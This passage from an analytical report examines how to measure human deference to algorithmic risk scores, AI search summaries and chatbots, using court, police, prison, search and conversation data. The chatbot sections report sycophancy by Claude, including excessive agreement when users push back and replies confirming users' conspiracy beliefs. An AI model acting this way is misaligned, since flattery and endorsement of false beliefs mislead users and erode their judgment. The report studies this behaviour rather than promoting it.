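| Judge chose signature bond, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool recommended signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
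| All departures from the tool, as a share of cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| All signature bonds, as a share of cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The 30.1% is a disagreement rate, because the judge had not seen the score, and the 24.5% is an override rate. Together they imply a retention rate of about 81%, so judges switched to the score's recommendation in roughly one disagreement out of five, assuming that the score never pushed a judge away from its own recommendation. The share of signature bonds was almost the same in both groups, so totals alone would not have shown that the score changed some decisions about whom to release.

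*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that the recommendations did not make judges better at telling who needed cash bail, and that the tool alone would generally have done worse than the judges. A lower override rate in this court would therefore have been a bad sign.

In the Dane County trial, and in any court that copies it, a judge's response to one score may depend on the other scores the judge has seen, which could distort the results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate this, reassigning cases to simulated judges who follow the tool to different degrees. The simulation shows that a trial's design can change the measured effect, but not that it did so in Dane County.

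### Spain's 95 percent

Spanish police appear to depart from scores much less often. When a woman reports domestic violence, officers fill in a questionnaire in VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for these cases, and a formula assigns one of five risk levels. The level determines her protection measures, which range from discreet checks to an alarm button. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm-auditing organization Eticas, reports that officers keep the level the formula assigns in 95% of cases. Eticas concludes that this leaves the decision to an algorithm.

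AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Eticas (2024) says it offered the ministry a free internal audit that never took place, so it had no internal records for a new count. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) cites Eticas when it states that police have changed only about 5% of ratings. These publications probably all repeat one measurement, but readers could easily mistake them for several measurements of a stable rate.

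The ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments since 2007, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That is a fair objection to Eticas' findings about women's experience of the system, but it doesn't settle whether the 95% figure is right. The ministry could confirm or correct that figure from its own records. Criminologist Juan José Medina says in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that researchers have not studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

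The figures for RisCanvi, the risk algorithm used in Catalan prisons, come mostly from Jordi Camps, who runs the prisons' rehabilitation services. Prison staff enter information about each inmate every six months, and about a hundred of them, called validators, decide whether the computed risk level is right. The system directly affected about 7,700 people in 2022, according to Euronews (2024). In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Camps says that validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. Pascual (2021), in the *El País* article *RisCanvi*, quotes him as saying that staff change the result in only 1%. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* puts changes at under 5%. These figures are compatible, but nobody has published the counts by year, so a trend can't be measured.

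Agreement that high suggests that validators defer, although some of it would occur anyway because most inmates get a low rating. If the formula and an independent assessor each rated nine inmates in ten as low risk, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Validators also work from the same facts as the formula, which should raise agreement further. But the computer scientist Carlos Castillo told Pascual that people who see the same 43 items of information predict reoffending only about as well as RisCanvi does, and neither is close to perfect. Two forecasts of that quality, made independently, would be unlikely to match 99% of the time, so validators probably start from the computed level and look for a reason to change it.

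Staff can also use their own judgment before any score exists. A prison psychologist who thinks an inmate is dangerous might mark a doubtful item, such as impulsiveness, as present. The formula then gives the rating she had in mind, and the record shows her agreeing with the algorithm.

Dribia audited 220,672 assessments from 2010 to 2021, mainly for accuracy. It found that the full version of RisCanvi failed to give a high rating to 72% of the inmates who later reoffended violently. The prison service had chosen cut-offs that avoid false alarms, which makes such misses more common. Validators who accept nearly every rating will let most of these errors through. The auditors also rebuilt the formulas and checked their copy by recalculating the ratings from the stored answers. If the prison service keeps the computed level separately from the validated one, researchers could use the same data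 to measure how often staff departed from the algorithm each year.

### What else moves the rate

The figures from the two countries range from 1% to about two-thirds:

| Officials | Departures | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Median Kentucky judge | about two-thirds | recommendations to release without money bail |
| Median Virginia judge | about 60% | recommendations of an alternative to prison |
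| Dane County judges | 24.5% | cases in which the judge saw the score |
| Spanish police using VioGén | about 5% | computed risk levels |
| Catalan prison staff using RisCanvi | 1% to 5% | computed risk levels |

The American figures count decisions that went against a recommended action, whereas the Spanish ones count changes to the rating itself, so the gap between them doesn't show that Spanish officials are many times more deferential. A Catalan official can leave a "high" rating unchanged and still grant the inmate leave, perhaps with an electronic tag. To get a figure comparable with Kentucky's, an analyst would have to compare ratings with leave decisions. This may be possible, because Dribia's data include 463,269 records of leave and other exits.

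Another reason officers rarely change VioGén's computed risk level is that they may raise it but never lower it, as Martínez Cristóbal explains. This rule protects women from officers who take a threat too lightly, but it hides disagreement when officers think the level is too high. If officers thought the level too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 5%, the system would record only the first group.

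How often officials depart from a risk score also depends on how much effort it takes. A Kentucky judge only had to say a few words on the phone, while a Spanish officer has to write an additional report explaining the disagreement. An overworked officer with mild doubts may therefore let the rating stand. If the ministry replaced the report with a drop-down menu, departures would probably rise within weeks, even though officers would trust the algorithm no less than before.

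Fear of blame, like paperwork, can discourage judges from departing from a recommendation. Albright compares two explanations for Kentucky's response to the 2011 law. Recommendations may only give judges information, or they may also shield judges from criticism, because a judge whose decision goes wrong can point to the legislature. Only under the second explanation should releases rise when judges already know the risk level. Releases rose by about 15 percentage points even among people accused of minor offenses who had no risk factors, for whom the score gave judges no new information. This fits the second explanation, although judges may also have wanted to comply with the law for its own sake.

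Officials can face more blame when they depart from a score. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over a low bail that was inconsistent with the risk assessment, after the released man committed a lethal crime. Martínez Cristóbal argues that Spanish officials face similar pressure because anyone who lowers a prisoner's rating is solely responsible for what happens next. The argument is based on legal texts and earlier research, not interviews with officials, so it offers a plausible motive for following scores but doesn't show how common that motive is. If it is common, one widely reported crime could reduce overrides for months, and an analyst who looked only at the override rate might mistake the drop for growing trust in the algorithm.

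Agencies can also adjust the tool to suit their staff. The Catalan prison service changed RisCanvi's cut-offs in 2011 and revised parts of the formula in 2017. If an agency moves its cut-offs closer to what its staff already decide, overrides will fall even if staff don't defer to the tool any more than before. Analysts can separate this effect from a rise in deference by applying the old cut-offs to new cases and counting how many overrides there would have been.

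### When the software showed the wrong score

Override records rarely show how officials respond to wrong scores, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see this. Staff there answer calls about children who may be at risk and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's public records. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

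For a time the software calculated some of the inputs incorrectly, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores. They found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval, which suggests that workers were not simply following the screen.

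This is better evidence than an experiment with invented cases, since the workers were making real decisions and did not know about the fault. It suggests that they were using their own information. They had heard the caller's account and could look up much of the family's history, so they had a fair chance of noticing a score that did not fit the case. An official with only the score and a few minutes would have less chance, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges in large American cities as short of both information and time. The Allegheny workers also had experience of screening calls without the tool. It is unknown whether people who learn the job with the tool would do as well.

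After each correction or update, an agency could review past cases to check whether decisions followed the score staff saw or the one they should have seen. No responsible agency would repeat the test by deliberately showing staff wrong scores about children.

### Generative AI leaves little to count

Judges have begun to use generative AI, and courts keep far less information about it than about risk scores. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity to help prepare court orders that contained serious errors. The judges had already withdrawn the orders after lawyers pointed out the mistakes. The public would probably never have learned that AI was involved if the drafts had been accurate.

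Some judges voluntarily disclose that they used AI. In a 2025 tax case, the British tribunal judge Christopher McNall said he had used AI to summarize documents and had checked the result. But under official guidance, judges in England and Wales generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, which list each system's purpose but not how often employees reject its output.

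None of these sources records anything comparable to an override. They may show that someone used AI, but not what the AI proposed, what the judge thought beforehand or what the judge changed. Disclosures are also a poor measure of how AI use changes over time, because they can increase when courts tighten their rules and decrease when AI becomes too ordinary to mention.

A court could create a comparable record by having its drafting software save the AI's proposed outcome and main findings, then comparing them with the signed decision. Counting edited words would not work, because a judge may rewrite every sentence and still keep the AI's conclusion, or reverse it by changing one word. This comparison would still miss the influence of AI summaries. If a summary of a 400-page file leaves out the one letter that helps the defendant, the judge has no recommendation to reject and may never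 learn about the letter.

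## Changes in how people search for information

Since May 2024, Google has placed AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, on many American results pages, with links to some of the websites they draw on. Browser records show which results page came up and what the person opened next, so researchers can tell when someone read only the AI summary. They have no such record when a judge reads only an AI's summary of a case file.

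People may read the AI summary in their search results and stop, or ask a chatbot without opening a search engine. Both habits suggest deference because the AI's answer may be the only one the person sees, but neither proves it. People may also ask an AI first and then open its sources to check the answer. More checking would not suggest deference, because people who check are using the AI's answer as a starting point.

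If a browser records that someone saw an AI summary and clicked nothing, that doesn't show whether they deferred to the AI. Suppose a man searches for a pharmacy's opening time, reads the correct answer, nine o'clock, and closes the browser. He has deferred about as much as someone who reads a bus timetable, because he had no view of his own to give up and nobody works out an opening time by reasoning. Suppose a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, reads that she can, and takes both. She has let the AI settle a question she might have thought about or taken to a pharmacist. The browser would record the same thing for both of them, even if she had disbelieved the summary and phoned the pharmacist.

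### Pew's study of 900 people's browsing

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the nonprofit Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. In April, the researchers repeated the searches and found that about 18% produced an AI summary. They then compared what people had done after searches with and without a summary.

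| Next step after a Google results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that summaries caused the differences in behavior. Google shows summaries more often for long searches and for questions, and people may behave differently after such searches anyway. The differences remained when the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits. But the link between summaries and ending a session was much weaker for searches that began with a question word. People often ended their sessions after those searches even without a summary, so the type of search explains part of the gap.

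The study's measures may also reflect things other than deference to AI. It counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, which would include a person who stopped to call a doctor. The 1% figure depends partly on Google's layout, because a phone may show none of the summary's sources until the user taps "Show more". If Google made those links more prominent, more people would probably click them without being any more careful than before.

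### What happened when an experiment hid the summaries

A randomized experiment has since confirmed that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. Google worked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of each group noticed no change or were unsure.

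Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. Of those searches, 72% ended without a click to an outside website when people could see the summary, and 54% when the extension hid it. When Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved about the same, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen revised the estimated increase in searches without a click from 33% to 34.5%.

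The experiment also shows that a search without a click is weak evidence of deference to AI. Out of every 100 searches with a visible summary, 72 ended without a click, but about 54 would have done so without the summary. The summary accounts for the other 18, a quarter of the 72. Counting all 72 as deference would overstate it about fourfold, even before excluding searches for simple facts such as opening times.

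When the summary disappeared, the first ordinary result gained the most clicks, rising from 12 to 23 per 100 searches. Someone who accepts whatever is on the top website is no more independent than someone who accepts the summary. In such cases the AI has replaced a website, much as it replaced a clerk in the refund example, and the searcher may have used little of their own judgment with either. People may therefore defer to AI more often now without deferring more often overall.

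Participants were equally satisfied with Google and rated the quality of its information the same whether or not they saw summaries. This fits the less worrying explanation that the summaries often told people what they needed to know. It doesn't show that the answers were right, since people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Participants who said at the start that they trusted AI information did not respond to the summaries in a clearly different way from the others, so a trust survey would not have identified who stopped clicking.

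The remaining 295 participants had all their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. About 70% of their searches ended without a click to an outside website, compared with 60% of all searches in the group that used Google as usual. This evidence is weaker because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed probably liked chatbots more than those who left.

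The experiment and the Pew study found differences in the same direction and of roughly the same proportion, but their figures do not form a trend. On pages with summaries, Pew found that people clicked a result in 8% of visits in 2025, while Agarwal and Sen found that people clicked an outside website in 28% of searches in 2026. Clicking had not tripled; the studies measured it differently. Pew counted every visit to a results page and matched the next address against results it collected weeks later, while Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly and counted them per search.

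### Why the share of searches without a click keeps rising

SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) reports that in the first four months of 2026, 68% of American Google searches ended without a click, up from 60% in 2024. SparkToro sells audience research software, and the study's author was about to publish a book on marketing without clicks. The data came from Similarweb, which sells web traffic data.

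Part of the rise may come from changes in data supplier. SparkToro used one company's panel of internet users for 2016 and 2019, another's for 2024 and Similarweb's for 2026, and its author concedes that the comparison is a bit of "apples and oranges". *Explaining zero-click search* (Rijo, 2026) reports that published estimates range from 22% to 68%. Given that range, a change of method could easily move the figure by eight points.

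The figure also includes searches that lead straight to another search, which rose by 7.2 points between 2024 and 2026. That rise could account for nearly all of the 7.6-point increase in SparkToro's headline figure, or for most of the 9.5-point fall it reports in searches with a click. A person who searches again has not accepted the first answer and stopped, either because the answer may have been useless or because it may have prompted a new question.

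The trend is also older than AI summaries. SparkToro's figure was about 45% in 2016 and 49% in 2019, when Google was showing sports scores, weather forecasts and short extracts from websites on its results pages.

Google can further raise the share of searches that end without a click just by showing more AI summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it shows them where they add something and it has high confidence in their quality. Pew found summaries on 18% of searches in March 2025, and Agarwal and Sen found them on 42% in early 2026. SparkToro puts the 2026 share at just over 20%, so the true increase is uncertain. But if the share did rise from 18% to 42%, and a summary makes a search 18 percentage points more likely to end without a click, such searches would become about four points more common (0.24 × 18) even if people were no readier to accept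 what a summary says.

Google disputes that websites are losing traffic overall, but it has not published the data. Search Engine Journal explains that Google's statements concern total clicks, which could hold steady if people search more, whereas SparkToro counts clicks per search. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people with and without summaries made about the same number of searches over two weeks, which is some evidence that summaries don't make up for lost clicks by encouraging more searching.

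These figures exclude people who go straight to a chatbot. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research in which people who took up chatbots made fewer web searches. This drop shows that people now take some questions to chatbots instead, but not whether those questions are routine, such as train times, or serious, such as chemotherapy.

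### Traffic at Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Reference sites lose visitors when people get their answers elsewhere. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, publishes its own count of readers, which Pew Research Center reports. Similarweb's estimate appears in *The Signpost* (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026), published in the same newspaper, uses public page-view data for 5,000 articles on important subjects in eight languages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how much of the change in traffic Google's AI summaries caused.

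| Measure of Wikipedia traffic | Period | Change | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human page views | 2024 to 2025 | about −8% | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Visits | 2022 to 2025 | −23% | Similarweb |
| Views of important articles in eight languages | 2016–2019 to 2025–2026 | −26% | Villa |
| Effect of AI summaries on search visits to English articles | May to December 2024 | about −5% | Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan |

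Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate is much smaller than Similarweb's and Villa's figures because they tried to exclude every other cause of the decline. They compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, since few readers of the German edition had AI summaries in 2024. After Google introduced the summaries in the United States, average monthly search visits fell 15.7% per English article, from 4,222 to 3,559, and 10.8% per German article. English articles therefore lost about 5.5% of their search visits relative to German ones (84.3% / 89.2% = 94.5%). A comparison with French articles gave 4.8%.

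Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole effect came from American readers, their search visits fell by 12% to 14%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes using search engine referrals as a measure.

The decline in Villa's longer series is harder to attribute to AI. English Wikipedia lost the least traffic of the eight editions, although English speakers have had the best chatbots for longest. Villa suspects that AI is probably the biggest cause but also names social media, apps and changes in Google's rankings. The pattern by subject is more suggestive. Views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell by 43% to 85%, while views of biographies and geography articles fell by less than 10% in half the languages. The losses were therefore steepest in subjects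 where readers often want an explanation, not in those where they might look up a date of birth or a city's population. This suggests that AI may not mainly be replacing trivial lookups, which matters here because explanations leave more room for deference.

Bots complicate every count of human readers. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* attributes 35% of page views to bots, and according to an article in The Signpost, filters always miss some. Suppose a site reports 100 million human views, but 8 million are from bots. If a better filter removes those the next year, reported human views will fall by 8%, the same as the drop the foundation reported, even if actual human views haven't changed.

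Errors can also hide a decline. A volunteer complained in *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*, a thread on Wikimedia's bug tracker Phabricator, that a jump in counted views across Latin-alphabet editions had made the statistics unreliable. Villa's latest year, April 2025 to March 2026, includes that jump. If the extra visitors were bots, readership fell by more than 26%.

Two studies that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found lower participation and fewer new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The studies measured activity on the site, so they don't show how many people still read old answers there. Changes to Google's page can't easily explain a fall in questions, and a programmer's question is seldom trivial. But a programmer can run a chatbot's code to see whether it works, which is often a better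 check than reading another person's reply. Many of those who left used to copy strangers' code and now copy a chatbot's, and some may test it more than they did before.

### Counting source checks on questions that matter

A better measure would leave out opening times and count how often people check the AI's answer when a mistake could hurt them. For questions about health, money and law, an analyst could calculate:

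**source-checking rate = searches in which the person opened a relevant source / searches that showed an AI answer**

Press Gazette's *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews* cites an estimate that AI summaries displaced links to major news brands' health articles 72% of the time in early 2026. The estimate comes from Sistrix, which sells search data to website owners.

Current rates of checking appear to be low. In the user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, and no other chatbot had higher rates. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from a system whose references were less accurate. But people in a study have little reason to check an answer they will never act on, and a single measurement can't show whether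 checking rates are changing.

Measuring a trend would require keeping the page layout the same each year, because in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, summaries reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page. Each year, a search company could show a small random group of users the first year's layout, with the AI answer in the same place and the same number of visible links. A second group would see no AI answer, to show how often people open websites without one. The Washington Post ran a test of this kind on its own website in late 2024, according to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026). It placed an AI answer above the search results for 10,922 randomly chosen readers and left the page unchanged for another 26,639.

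A changing mix of questions could distort this rate, just as a changing mix of patients can distort override rates. Analysts can prevent this by calculating a separate rate for each topic and combining the rates with the same weights every year.

Some people open a source to buy something or to read more about an answer they already accept, and a nurse may recognize a correct answer without opening anything. To test whether doubt prompts clicks, a company could examine summaries that later proved wrong, as researchers did with the faulty scores in Allegheny County. If people opened sources no more often for those summaries than for correct ones, clicking did little to protect them from errors.

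Google and Microsoft could calculate all of this from data they already hold. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft judges whether a search without a click succeeded. Trained reviewers watched recordings of search sessions and rated a search as successful if the person seemed to find what they wanted, whether or not the answer was true. They rated 53.2% of searches without a click as successful, and 93.5% of searches with one. The sample overrepresented difficult sessions, so these figures don't describe searches in general. Microsoft then trained a model to predict the ratings from scrolling, time on the page and reworded searches, and has applied it to about 4,000 experiments. The model is only moderately good at distinguishing successful from unsuccessful searches when there is no click, scoring 68% on a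 scale where guessing scores 50%.

A search company has little reason to publish a low checking rate for its own AI answers, so independent researchers would need to measure the rate themselves. An extension like Agarwal and Sen's could keep the layout constant without Google's help, because it rewrites the page inside the participant's browser. In their experiment, people who saw summaries clicked through to a website in 28% of the searches that produced a summary. Researchers would need about 3,400 searches on consequential questions each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%. If one search in ten concerns health, money or law, each participant would make about four such searches in two weeks, so the study would need more than 800 people, and somewhat more to allow for each person's habits. It would still cover only desktop computers, and SparkToro assumes that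 two-thirds of searches happen on phones.

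## Requests for decisions in chatbot conversation records

People usually describe their problem to a chatbot in their own words and say what help they want. Search records rarely include this information. The companies that run chatbots store these conversations, so they can count how often people ask an AI to decide something for them. Most of the published figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

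### Four kinds of request

Suppose a woman has a job offer in another city. She could ask a chatbot for:

- **Information:** what does a two-bedroom apartment cost there?
- **Options:** what could she ask for besides a higher salary?
- **A verdict:** is this a good offer?
- **An instruction:** should she take the job or stay where she is?

A user with a job offer who asks a chatbot about rent is hardly inviting it to replace her judgment. She is if she asks whether to accept the offer or what to do, although she may have already decided and only want to hear the other side. She can also hand over a choice by asking the chatbot to do a task. For example, if it writes her reply to the employer and she sends it after a glance, she has let it decide how hard to bargain.

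No published category matches these four. OpenAI sorts messages into "asking", "doing" and "expressing". In its published classification instructions, "asking" includes both a question about who followed Lincoln as president and a question about what to look for in a health plan. The share of asking messages could therefore rise because people look up more trivia.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a narrower category, limited to conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. These made up about 6% of a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, filtered for unique users. More than half of the personal guidance conversations concerned health or careers. The category leaves out factual questions but still combines requests for options, verdicts and instructions.

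How often people push back against Claude's answers is some evidence of whether they simply accept them. In the same study, people pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in 15%, on average, of conversations on other topics. But Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of the conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. When Claude gives way, it adopts the person's judgment, so the person can keep a bad idea without deferring to anyone.

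### Counting without reading the conversations

Anthropic's analysis tool, formerly called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, lets researchers study conversations without reading them. Sharma and colleagues used it in these steps:

1. They drew a random sample of conversations.
2. A small, cheap AI model discarded conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
3. A stronger model rated each remaining conversation against written definitions.
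4. That model also described the relevant behavior, and software grouped similar descriptions together.
5. A model wrote a summary of each group, and the researchers worked from these summaries and the totals.

OpenAI removes personal details and then classifies 100,000 messages from each month. It adds small random errors to the totals so that they don't reveal anything about a particular message. It also leaves out people who declare an age under 18 or have opted out of having their data used for training (OpenAI, 2026). Its figures therefore can't show whether teenagers defer more than adults, and may underrepresent people who are wary of AI companies.

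With 100,000 messages a month, a change of about half a percentage point in a common category is unlikely to be due to chance. Misclassification is a bigger problem, because mistakes are hard to find when nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside researchers wrote their own questions for the tool, and warns that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories. A Stanford team tested each of its questions on ten public chatbot conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports that the model's labels matched the human labels 56% of the time in the first check.

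Errors matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations contains it, and the model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it will flag about 90 real cases and 100 false ones. If a change in how people write doubles the false flags, the total will rise from about 190 to about 290, even though the behavior is no more common.

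The model can also flag conversations that show the opposite of what researchers are looking for. Sharma and colleagues looked for people who treat Claude as an authority over them, for instance by calling it "Master". In the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations, people made Claude call *them* "Master".

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. They call these "potential" distortions because a transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its summary of the study:

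| Potential for | What the model looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms doubtful beliefs or gives false information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The person leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The person leaves value-laden decisions or actions to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

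The last two rows are closer to deference than the first. Reality distortion most often came from flattery. In some severe cases, people described a conspiracy against them and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Those people had the idea before Claude endorsed it, though some then built on Claude's replies.

The moderate rate of action distortion is more informative about ordinary deference than the severe rate. A conversation counts as moderate if the person regularly hands over significant decisions and keeps asking "what should I do", and as severe only if they hand over many decisions in different parts of their life. In the most common pattern, Claude wrote complete messages or scripts, often for use with a partner or relative, and people appeared to use them unchanged.

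Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of conversations about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The definitions explain part of this difference. The study treats technical help as harmless and screens most of it out, so a programmer who accepts every design decision Claude proposes would not count.

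Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as disempowering in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to give another person authority over them. The flagged rate could therefore be higher or lower than the actual rate of deference. It leaves out a man who asks Claude which of two dishwashers to buy and orders the one Claude recommends, but includes a man whose fears Claude merely repeated back to him.

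The model that rated the conversations came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). In ordinary traffic, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass over 99.9% of the time for each kind of distortion, though it would do worse on a test set with more severe cases. Sharma and colleagues say their figures should not be read as precise.

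In 0.018% of conversations, what users told Claude suggested that they had acted against their own values on its advice. Typically they had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Both figures are probably large underestimates, because most people have no reason to report back to a chatbot.

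Users can rate conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A company that used ratings to check whether people were deferring wisely would miss these users.

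Ratings could also change the AI, since companies use human preferences to train chatbots. If people rate firm verdicts highly, chatbots may learn to give more of them, and conversation records would then show more deference caused by the product. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations and a preference model, which is software that scores possible replies during training. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

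### Why the flagged rate rose in 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not draw a random sample from 2024. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated, which the company keeps longer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

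A shift toward personal topics explains only part of the rise. The six topics with the highest rates all became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics.

A change in what people choose to rate could produce the rest. Suppose people rate 1,000 conversations in a month. Half are complaints about basic failures, such as Claude ignoring an instruction, and none of these are flagged. Of the other 500, 25 are flagged, so the overall rate is 2.5%. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the rate becomes 25 out of 700, or 3.6%. The same thing can happen within a topic such as relationships, because people complain about basic failures there too. Calculating the trend for thumbs-up conversations alone would remove most of this effect.

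People may also have become more open about their troubles. Signs of vulnerability, such as distress or a recent crisis, rose substantially over the year, and Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives became that much harder. Someone who asked in 2024 how to answer a text from her sister might add in 2025 that she has been crying all week. The model then has more to flag, though she is handing over the same decision.

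The sharp increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The rise took several months, so the releases alone are unlikely to explain it. But the ratings depend partly on Claude's replies, which a new model can change immediately. In Anthropic's later tests on relationship conversations that had gone badly with earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 was excessively agreeable half as often as Opus 4.6. A similar change could lower the rate of reality distortion in 2026 even if people asked for just as many verdicts. Rating people's messages without Claude's replies would reduce this problem, though earlier replies would still influence what people ask next.

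The rise is therefore weak evidence that people were deferring more. A change in who presses the thumbs-up button could also explain it, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause.

A company could get a much better series by rating a random sample of conversations every month and saving the totals before it deletes the conversations. The December 2025 sample could be the starting point. Even for severe action distortion, the rarest kind, 1.5 million conversations contain about 250 cases, so a change of about 18% between two samples of that size would be larger than chance alone would usually produce. The company would also need to keep the rating model and its instructions fixed, or re-rate some old conversations with each new version.

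### Is ChatGPT becoming more of an advisor?

OpenAI has a longer series from random samples, though its categories are broader. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes a 2025 study in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations. The study classed about 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. OpenAI says asking is growing and concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. The economist David Deming, who worked on the study, told Marketplace's *What are people using AI chatbots for* (2025) that the biggest use was "practical guidance", meaning personally tailored advice and instructions. That topic also includes tutoring and brainstorming, so its size doesn't show how many people wanted a decision.

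A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) announced a shift in the other direction. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as they are outside work. A comparison between two settings can't establish a shift over time. Outside work, "asking" was still the largest category.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers each month from July 2024 to September 2026, so an analyst could check it for a trend. OpenAI publishes the three categories separately for work and other messages, which helps because a change in the amount of work use could alter the overall shares. The data exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If employees move their drafting and coding to those products, the published share of "doing" messages will fall even if people delegate as much as before.

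Records collected outside the company show another pattern. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analyzed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to share their complete ChatGPT histories. It compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share classed as asking fell by 10.6 percentage points, while doing fell by 3.0 and expressing rose by 13.7.

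These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied different people, gave each conversation one main label, whereas OpenAI labels single messages, and defined expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. One of them read 400 of the expressing conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. A user in India described a long-distance relationship and asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. A student in Pakistan asked whether working only near deadlines was "practically good or bad". Both wanted verdicts, so requests for verdicts could become more common even as the share labeled asking falls.

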